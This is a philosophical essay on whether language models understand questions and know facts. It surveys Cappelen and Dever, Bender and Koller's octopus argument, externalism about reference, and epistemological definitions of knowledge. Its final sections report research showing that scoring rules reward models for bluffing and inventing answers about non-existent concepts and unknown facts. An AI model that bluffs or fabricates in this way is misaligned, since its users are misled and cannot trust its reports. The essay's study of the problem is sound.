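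Cappelen and Dever link understanding a question to knowing what its words mean. Showing that a model uses words correctly is not enough for them, because a sceptic can grant this and still deny that the model knows what the words mean. They leave consciousness out of their argument, so they don't need to show that the model consciously grasps those meanings.

Some philosophers think that understanding requires consciousness. John Searle, best known for the Chinese Room thought experiment, held that a mental state can have content of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, report that earlier writers on understanding tended to dismiss the idea that it requires consciousness, but that some recent ones think it requires something like conscious imagination. For example, most people can accept that the Sun is 1,300,000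 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn gives them a better, or perhaps a different, kind of understanding of that fact.

That example is about astronomy, and understanding words seems to require less. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, quotes Gottlob Frege's remark that when we use the word "integral", we are very rarely conscious of everything that belongs to its sense. Usually we have only the word in mind, with a dim knowledge that we could recall the sense if we wished. The same is true of "capital" in a quiz question. Michael Dummett pointed out that a sentence can puzzle us on first hearing and become clear on reflection, so understanding is sometimes an event. But that event might be working out how the sentence fits together, which a system could perhaps do without being conscious.

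### The nurse and the lightning strike

In 2002, Dean Pettit argued against what he calls the epistemic view, that to understand a word is to know a fact about it. His doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Language* (2001), explains how this view arises from what sounds like a truism, that to understand a word is to know what it means. The German word "Hund" means dog, so knowing what "Hund" means is surely knowing that it means dog, which is a fact about the word.

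The epistemic view is wrong that knowing what a sentence means is enough for understanding it. Green (2009) points out in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning* that a reliable source might tell you that a certain Hopi sentence means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. You would then know what the sentence means, but you wouldn't understand it, because you couldn't tell how its parts produce that meaning. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since they infer knowledge from understanding, not the reverse.

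Pettit's counterexample is a problem for that direction too. A traveller in Germany who speaks moderately good German comes across the unfamiliar word "Krankenschwester" and asks an old man what it means. The man correctly says that it means nurse, but he is senile, knows no English and says "It means nurse" to every tourist he meets. The traveller now has a true belief about the word, but only by luck, so he doesn't know what it means. Pettit argues that the traveller still understands the word. If a German tells him that the Krankenschwester is nice, he will correctly take this to mean that the nurse is nice.

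Weatherson and Sennett, whose reply Green discusses, disagree and think that the traveller does know what the word means. They put him in a ballroom with six native German speakers and six people who speak only English, and ask how many people in the room know what "Krankenschwester" means. They say seven. Green says six, and thinks that the traveller doesn't yet understand the word either. Green compares him to someone who wins a mysterious gadget in a raffle and, by pure guesswork, attaches it to his bicycle's power meter, which happens to be the right place. He is disposed to use the gadget correctly, but he doesn't understand what it is for until he goes for a ride and sees that it works. Similarly, Green thinks that the traveller will both understand "Krankenschwester" and know what it means after a few conversations in which nobody looks puzzled.

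The comparison is less convincing for the traveller's first conversation. "The Krankenschwester is nice" would make just as much sense if the word meant baker, so hearing it doesn't confirm his belief about the word. Yet he takes from it what the speaker meant to tell him. Pettit can call that understanding, and Green can call it a lucky success. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either description.

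Another of Pettit's cases is closer to a language model's situation. Lightning strikes an English speaker in a square in Munich and alters his brain so that he can use German. A crowd gathers, and he finds their speech as intelligible as English. Pettit says that the man now understands German. Green replies that the man also has evidence about what the words mean, because the bystanders, as he interprets them, are saying just what one would expect people to say to someone who has been hit by lightning.

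A language model also gets its abilities through a change to its workings, without first being told what words mean. But the lightning produced the right abilities by chance, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to fit how people use words, so it is no coincidence when the model uses "capital" correctly. Pettit's method of separating understanding from knowledge depends on luck, so it hardly applies to models. Critics who think that models lack knowledge of meaning need a different reason, for instance that a model has no beliefs about words at all.

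### Other accounts of understanding

Longworth doubts that understanding is knowledge of meaning for another reason, which is that there are other things it could be. He distinguishes the ability to understand, the event of coming to understand and the resulting state, and each of these can concern either a sentence's standing meaning or what someone says with it on an occasion. He then concentrates on the state of having understood what someone said. If Florence suggests that smoking is not addictive, her listener's understanding might consist in any of the following:

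- knowing that Florence suggested this;
- knowing, or being acquainted with, the content of her suggestion;
- hearing her words against a background of the right abilities;
- being sensitive to the relation between her words and that content.

Longworth provisionally concludes that none of the four views satisfactorily explains how listeners gain knowledge from what people tell them. That includes the view that understanding is knowledge of what the speaker said. If sensitivity were enough for understanding, though, a model might understand a question without knowing any facts about English. It would only have to respond to differences in what the words express, which is easier.

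So even for people, understanding a question may not entail knowing what its words mean, but it is still evidence of that knowledge. Nearly everyone who understands "Krankenschwester" learned it from competent speakers and has had many chances to discover a mistake, so we can expect them to know what it means. Cappelen and Dever claim only that much. The lack of a strict entailment would be a bigger problem for critics who argue in reverse, from a model's not knowing what the words mean to its not understanding the question. If understanding doesn't strictly require knowledge of meaning, then showing that a model lacks this knowledge is evidence for their conclusion, but not proof.

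### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that models can't know what words mean is about what they learn from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning, because it encounters only the form of language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding e means recovering i from it. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same across uses.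 A listener works out s and combines it with what she knows about the speaker and the situation to arrive at i. Text supplies only expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of them is enough to reconstruct either relation.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. He has never seen any of the things they talk about. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

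At first this goes well, because most of the messages are small talk and O only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O can't build one because he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" in reply to similar messages, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, though Bender and Koller say that she is the one giving the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means. A would now discover the deception, but the bear kills her before she can.

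Besides making a claim about meaning, Bender and Koller use the story to predict that a system trained only on form will eventually produce responses that show it doesn't understand. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They were wrong to think that no pure language model could do this sum, since later models trained in the same way on much more text do such sums easily. Today's assistants also give sensible advice about bears.

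Bender and Koller argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that models are too small to memorise even their training text. To predict it well, they have to find patterns that also apply to sentences they haven't seen. Søgaard thinks this gives them at least inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another. For example, buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things in the world, and a model's good advice about bears doesn't by itself show that its word "bear" refers to bears. Bender and Koller could therefore still be right that a model trained only on text doesn't learn meaning, even though they were wrong to predict that it couldn't give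 such advice.

However, Bender and Koller's argument applies to fewer systems than one might expect. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do, and say it would be absurd to expect it to run a program and give the right output. But real code includes tests that state which output a program should give for a certain input, and they accept that a system equipped to recognise these tests would have partial access to what the code means. They say the same about text accompanied by photographs, or by signs of whether a conversation succeeded. Many of today's assistants have learned from images and from people's rankings of their replies, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them.

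Some philosophers hold that only this feedback from people connects a chatbot's words to the world. Søgaard objects that pretraining might produce a network so good that feedback would change none of its weights. There could then be two identical networks, one that had received feedback and one that hadn't, and on this view only the first network's words would refer to anything. He finds this absurd, but a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history.

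### Words that come with a history

Cappelen and Dever reject the octopus argument because it sets the wrong standard. Bender and Koller stress that O couldn't pick out a coconut if someone showed him one, but competent speakers often can't pick out the things they talk about either. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing in her mind distinguishes them from elms.

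Examples like this support externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history and how experts use it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models. They imagine that ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that a student named Luke sends a friend the same sentence after reading it in a very short, mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result.

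Luke's beliefs can't explain how he refers to Peano, because the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is false, and is true of Gödel instead. He refers to Peano because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano himself. The ants' marks have no such history. A language model trained on the same article gets the name from the same chain, so Mandelkern and Linzen reject the claim that models have only form to work with. They argue that models work with forms that have "particular histories of referential use". It is still an open question whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, as Luke does and the ants don't. The model converses much as members do, which is some evidence that it belongs, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter.

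Cappelen and Dever are more confident. They point out that we can talk about Plato, who died long ago, and about mountains in China that we have never visited, because other people's words connect us to them. A model trained on an enormous written record has similar connections. They also treat it as an observation that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, but that assumes what Bender and Koller dispute. The examples about people are more useful because they don't assume anything about models.

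### A word can have a meaning that its user doesn't know

If the externalist reply succeeds, the word "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, but it doesn't follow that the model knows what "Paris" means. A tourist who reads aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook produces words that refer to things, and she may not know what any of them mean. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the relation between words and things, whereas they ask only whether the system's words stand in that relation. They think a word's history could make it refer to something even if the model had no access to that history.

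The reply does help indirectly with the question of knowledge, because it shows that knowing what a word means requires less than one might think. If people who can't recognise a beech still know, at least in part, what "beech" means, then never having seen France doesn't prevent a model from knowing what "France" means.

The comparison is imperfect because Luke, though ignorant about Peano, knows that "Peano" is a person's name and has some idea of what a proof is. A model trained only on text has no contact with the things any of its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen's closing thought experiment is closer to the model's situation. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably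 say that he has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things he has never encountered.

Izzy's case suggests that isolation alone doesn't rule out reference, and perhaps doesn't rule out understanding either. But Izzy is human, so we assume that he wants to get out and intends his readers to understand him. Someone who doubts that a model has desires or intentions won't think it is like Izzy.

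### Does a meaningful answer require an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build on this doubt to argue that a model's words don't even have literal meanings. On their account, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and language models can't have such intentions.

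They begin their defence of the first claim with an ambiguous word. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she can see a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Yet what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this applies to all words, because any series of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using. Sita counts as having the intention if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", even without a conscious plan.

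Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models can't have even such implicit intentions:

- The software cuts text into tokens that often don't correspond to units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same code whichever sense the writer had in mind.
- The same kind of network can process images, sequences of amino acids or recordings of brain activity, and nothing in its numbers tells it that they stand for language.
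- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.
- The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model may give incompatible answers to the same question. When Sita gives directions to New York University she can choose among many wordings, but they all express the same beliefs.

The first of these is true only at the start of the process. "Capital" is ambiguous too, and in a book of riddles the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "F". The code for "capital" is the same in a riddle and in a geography quiz, but attention then revises the numbers based on the surrounding text. A model can therefore reply "F" after a page of riddles and "Paris" after a page of geography, so something inside it must differ between the two cases. The point about other kinds of data would also apply to people, since the nerve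 signals from Sita's ears aren't labelled as representing English. The point about training looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against, because what a procedure rewards doesn't fully determine what the resulting system represents. The last point no longer applies if an engineer turns off the randomness.

These replies weaken the case against intentions but don't show that models have any. A network could distinguish two uses of "capital" even if none of its states were about cities or letters. We need evidence from inside the models to tell whether any of their states are.

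The claim that meaning needs intentions is also disputed, and Stone and Stojnić reject it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer externalists by citing Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who thought that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, as long as it can be implicit. They leave open whether models have it, but warn against demanding more of models than of young children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

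Another suggestion is that a model's output inherits its meaning, the way a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, but only because it preserves the words Carson chose. A model composes new sentences, so there may be no author whose intention a given sentence preserves. Defenders reply that the model copies words that already have meanings, and that its training makes it sensitive to whether a combination of words makes sense.

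If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that bats can. She assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant, and she learns something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this to reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. But they say that readers of the ant's trail will readily admit, if pressed, that it has no meaning. Many users of ChatGPT would not say the same about its answers.

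Even if this argument succeeded, it would not directly show that the model failed to understand the question. The user who asked about France had ordinary intentions, so the question had a meaning even if the reply did not. The claim that models have no implicit beliefs about what words mean is more relevant, because if it is right, a model doesn't know what the words in the question mean.

### Must a competent speaker be a cooperative one?

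Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, raises a similar doubt with an ethical argument. A cooperative speaker takes account of what the other person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. If someone asks for directions, for example, the speaker tries to get them right. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, and argues that anyone who benefits from it in a joint activity ought to return it, because otherwise they are free riding. Almotahari concludes that language models don't have discursive respect for us, because if they did, we would owe them the same, and we don't.

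It follows that today's models aren't cooperative speakers. Almotahari then argues that they can't make assertions, because asserting something, in the relevant sense, requires the ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively. Almotahari takes this to cast doubt on whether they are semantically competent, meaning roughly whether they know what their words mean, but says the argument doesn't resolve that doubt.

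The argument depends heavily on the claim about what we owe to models, which is at least as controversial as the claim that models aren't cooperative. Someone who thinks that a model does take her goals into account could instead conclude that she owes it something.

The connection between cooperation and competence is also doubtful. A lifelong swindler may never have discursive respect for anybody, yet he needs to know what his words mean for the swindle to work. Almotahari follows a tradition on which deceitful speech is possible only where people regularly cooperate. But other people can do the cooperating, as they do in the swindler's case, and a language model learns from text that many cooperative people wrote. Understanding a question is also different from asserting an answer, since a reader of Latin can understand Cicero without ever asserting anything in Latin.

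### Understanding what, and how well?

Chen and colleagues recommend making the question of whether models understand language more specific by asking "Does S understand T?", which requires specifying the system S and the target T. S might be a type of network, a particular trained model, or that model with access to the internet. T might be the word "capital", the whole question containing that word, or the political geography of France, and a system could understand one of these much better than another. They also start from the common idea that understanding comes in degrees, because one can see more or less of how the parts of something are connected.

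Chen and colleagues illustrate two accounts of understanding with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of the test items right. EQUATION calculates the distance with the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76 per cent right because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better on an ability-based account, which takes understanding to consist in performing well. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal structure, so EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time. Either account can also include a requirement about the system's history, such as the one that externalists discuss, or about conscious experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose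 among these accounts, but recommend that people who make claims about machine understanding say which one they are using.

If understanding comes in degrees, then presumably so does the knowledge of meaning it requires. A six-year-old who says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may think that a capital is just a country's most important city. She knows only part of the meaning of "capital", but she understands the question well enough to answer it. Similarly, a model might know a lot about what follows from a city being a capital and still have gaps that no adult speaker would have.

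Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject this, because they think a model's states aren't about cities at all, and so would deny it even the child's partial understanding. For anyone who hasn't accepted their argument, the example shows how little knowledge of meaning is needed to understand the question about France. If understanding a question means being able to tell what would count as an answer, the model has to distinguish possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Lyon", from "the euro", but it doesn't have to fully understand what a capital is.

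## From correct answers to knowledge

A model can understand a question without having any idea of the answer, so the argument for belief needs a further step. For that step, Cappelen and Dever appeal to reliable success in answering a variety of questions.

### What a run of correct answers rules out

Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 0.25 probability of getting it right, so one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. If she guesses on 20 such questions, the probability that she gets them all right is 0.25²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. A perfect score therefore almost rules out the possibility that she guessed on every question, though she could still have guessed correctly on one of them.

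A random guesser is less likely to come up with "Paris" than to pick the right one of four options, because the world has nearly 200 capitals, but people seldom guess at random. A candidate who always names the country's largest city will be right about France, Spain and Peru, and will get full marks on any test that leaves out countries like Australia, Turkey and Brazil. Another may have seen the paper beforehand, copied from a neighbour, or noticed that the examiner always makes the correct option the longest. Each of these would explain 20 correct answers as well as knowledge does, so more questions of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, though a different test might. The candidate who relies on size will get Australia wrong, and the one who copies will do worse after moving desks. Memorised answers are harder to classify, since memorising is also how most people come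 to know capitals.

Repeating a question can help show whether a model knows the answer, because a person who knows something one day normally still knows it the next. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the 22 questions it analysed were accurate, but there were a few clear failures of consistency, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

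### Containing knowledge and knowing something

An encyclopedia contains knowledge about France, but it doesn't know that Paris is the capital. "Knowledge" can mean stored information or a subject's knowing that something is so. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use this difference to challenge the quick argument that models know things because they answer correctly. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow because they carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Likewise, we might learn the capital of France from a model just because its weights carry that information, without the model knowing it.

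The two senses are easy to confuse in AI research. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that many researchers follow a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is …". But a model may supply "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is "The city which is the capital of Germany is called …". Success with one wording may be enough to show what information a model stores, but it is poor evidence that the model knows what the capital of Germany is.

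So the fact that a model contains a lot of geographical knowledge does not show that it knows the capital of France. But a model differs from snow and encyclopedias in that it responds to the question and composes a reply, whereas a person has to find and interpret the relevant part of the snow or the encyclopedia.

### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether this difference matters. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. If it is right, the reply "Paris" is like a line in a library book, whereas if models are more like librarians, the reply comes from an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. A book and a librarian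 would both supply the word "Paris", so we can't tell from the answer alone which view is right.

Lederman and Mahowald show that writing new sentences isn't enough to make a language model more than a library, even though a library holds only what people have put there. They describe a simple program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name from its stock of texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The sentence inherits its meaning from the human writers who supplied its words and structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the same could be true of much of what language models write.

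Lederman and Mahowald propose a harder test, in which a model must use a new name to refer to something when no earlier text connects the two. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. That reference probably didn't come from the training text, because nobody is likely to have called him that before. In a stricter version of the test, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names.

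A defender of the library view could say that a person's intentions, perhaps those of the user who wrote the prompt, determine what the new name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining that a machine feeding random text to a model happens to produce the same prompt. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader's intentions, but this makes it hard to explain why the same words would mean nothing if the wind had traced them in sand. They find it simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. So anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should take success on these tasks as some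 evidence that models have beliefs.

The Starlight reply is only weak evidence of success. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, so the description leaves some doubt about whom the model meant, if it meant anyone. It would help to ask where Marion Starlight practised law and check whether the model's answers still fit Robespierre, who practised in Arras. Lederman and Mahowald accept that much more work is needed to establish how reliably models succeed, and they assume success to see what would follow. Even if models are more like librarians, a librarian doesn't know everything she says, so we still need to ask what knowing requires.

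### What the main definitions imply about "Paris"

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Paris is the capital of France, so by this definition the model knows that if it believes it and has a good enough reason to. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief may not be enough. In one example of the problem, John sees a dog in a field and takes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight elsewhere in the field. His belief that there is a sheep in the field is justified, but it is true only by luck, so he doesn't know it.

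Reliabilists respond that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The model could then know that Paris is the capital of France without being able to give a reason. But whether it does depends on how we describe the process. A model may be almost perfectly reliable at answering questions about European capitals but much less reliable on questions in general. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too.

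Fierro and colleagues use a related but more demanding definition, based on Linda Zagzebski's work, on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. They count a model as knowing something only if truthfulness alone motivates its belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that pretraining doesn't give a model's internal states the goal of truth, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. They argue that later training can give them that goal if human raters reward truthful answers. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained this way would hardly have truthfulness as its only motive, and many people wouldn't meet that condition either.

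Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic. He thinks we can't analyse it as belief plus something else, and he explains belief in terms of knowledge. On this view, there is no list of simpler conditions to check in the case of "Paris". Fierro and colleagues interpret the view as requiring a fact to be in the model's "knowledge bank", and mention an extreme version on which a model knows whatever it outputs. That version can't be what Williamson means, because it would allow a model to know something false, such as that Lyon is the capital of France.

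Fierro and colleagues draw a practical definition from J. L. Austin, in which knowing is the ability to make correct and relevant assertions about a subject. A model that knows that Paris is the capital of France should also be able to say which city an ambassador to France would probably live in. This definition is the easiest to apply to a model, since it only requires asking more questions.

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is just true belief, but he is strict about belief, which has to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues formalize this by saying that a model believes a proposition p in the strict sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

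- It has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.
- It believes every q that follows from p.
- It believes no q that implies that p is false.

Nobody meets the second condition if we take it literally, because even simple beliefs about numbers have consequences that no one has worked out. In practice, we can only test a sample of a belief's consequences.

Fierro and colleagues applied some of these definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that by Sartwell's definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because it contradicts itself. By the traditional definition it does know this, because it could correctly explain, step by step, why they are mammals. It also knows this by the practical definition, because its answer about eggs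 is true of most mammals.

It's doubtful that the model's answers contradict each other, though. People who say that birds fly aren't denying that penguins are birds, and "mammals do not lay eggs" may be the same kind of rough generalisation. The model's step-by-step explanation included the statement that platypuses lay eggs "instead of giving birth to live young like most other mammals".

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

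Fierro and colleagues also surveyed researchers on these definitions. Of the 105 respondents, 50.4 per cent considered themselves philosophers and 36.2 per cent computer scientists, with the rest in both groups or neither. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement of each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
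|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Practical ability | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

In the survey, 54 per cent of the philosophers said that language models know nothing now, and 11 per cent said that they know something. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent said they know nothing and 34 per cent said they know something. More people thought that models could know things in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists). Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can have knowledge, so most of those who said models know nothing now must have had another reason.

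Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they prefer different definitions, but that can't be the whole explanation. The groups supported the virtue definition at similar rates, yet the computer scientists were three times as likely to say that models know things. The computer scientists may have a higher opinion of what models can do.

The survey was also small, so 11 per cent of the philosophers is about six people. All the respondents were volunteers whom the team found through mailing lists and personal contacts. Fierro and colleagues say that the word "useful" may have put people off the practical definition, and that they left the requirement of coherence out of the statement about true belief. The survey dates from 2024, so it doesn't measure what researchers think of current models.

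### Does a model have a reason to say "Ulaanbaatar"?

Cappelen and Dever discuss at length an objection based on the traditional definition of knowledge. According to this objection, a language model can't gather evidence because it has no senses. Without evidence it can't be justified, and without justification it can't know anything.

Cappelen and Dever first point out that models can give reasons. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it answered yes and cited the band's abrasive sound, dark lyrics and do-it-yourself approach. This shows that a model can produce a justification, but not that it gave its answer because of that justification. The example also doesn't help much with bare facts, such as that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. ChatGPT can state this, but it is less clear what evidence it has.

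Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that a model knows something because its training text told it. They argue that a model doesn't understand English during training, and that a text can't tell anything to a reader who doesn't understand it. They add that models reject some claims in their training text and know things that weren't in it. But the point about English seems to apply only to early training. If the finished model understands English, as they believe, it presumably began to do so before training ended.

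Cappelen and Dever suggest a toy model of belief, which they call Saying-to-Believing. On this model, ChatGPT is inclined to say "Ulaanbaatar" because of its training, and it believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia because it is inclined to say so. The inclination is also its evidence. They compare this to our sense of grammar. An English speaker can hear that a silly sentence about friendly milk is grammatical and that a jumble of words isn't, usually without being able to explain why. She acquired this sense through long exposure to English and an inborn capacity to learn from it, and we accept it as evidence of what is grammatical. Cappelen and Dever ask why a model's inclination to continue a text one way couldn't also be evidence for the model. They even suggest that the inclination might be a kind of perception, by which the model sees what the capital is. They offer all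 this tentatively and allow that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

The comparison is weak because what is grammatical in English depends largely on how English speakers talk, so someone who learns from their talk is learning from what her judgements are about. The capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on which words usually follow "The capital of Mongolia is". A model's inclination is good evidence about Mongolia only if what people write about Mongolia is mostly true. For capitals it is, but on subjects where popular myths are common, a model trained only to predict text will be inclined to repeat them. A model's inclinations are therefore better evidence on some topics than on others. This doesn't refute Cappelen and Dever, since eyesight is also more reliable in some conditions than in others.

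### False answers that a model is inclined to give

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. According to Saying-to-Believing, the model believed each date when it gave it, and had evidence for it. It seems more natural to say it was guessing.

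Cappelen and Dever could reply that only a strong and stable inclination amounts to belief. The three dates suggest that the network had spread its probability over many possibilities and the software happened to pick these, whereas a model will answer "Paris" every time. But some false answers are more stable. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials, although there is only one. Cappelen and Dever could accept that the model falsely believed there was more than one, much as a person can be misled by an optical illusion into a false belief.

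Inclinations that depend on how one asks are a bigger problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six small open models on concepts that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a concept means, but answered wrongly only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked directly whether it exists. So a model may explain a concept and, in another conversation, correctly deny that it exists. On the toy account, the model then has conflicting beliefs. It might instead be bluffing, like a student who explains a term she suspects the examiner invented.

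Kalai and colleagues think that training encourages bluffing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so on average guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores on these tests end up with models that guess. A student who is unsure of a date but writes "30 September" in an exam is inclined to give that answer without believing it. If models can be in a similar position, then being inclined to say something isn't enough to count as believing it. Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT's inclination to say something needn't reflect any belief, but that may be wrong if a model can hold information that it doesn't state.

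Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Now consider the task of telling valid statements from errors when half the examples come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They show that

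error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. So a model that rarely produced errors would have to be good at recognising them. For birthdays this is impossible unless the training text gives the date, because birthdays follow no pattern. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes |V|/|E| small. One consequence is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

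A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text. The result shows why the same model can be reliable about capitals and unreliable about birthdays, and why a reliabilist should judge it topic by topic. It gives no reason to doubt the answer "Paris", since the training text gives the capital of France many thousands of times.

### How often models make up answers

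Some newer tests discourage guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing is better than refusing only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

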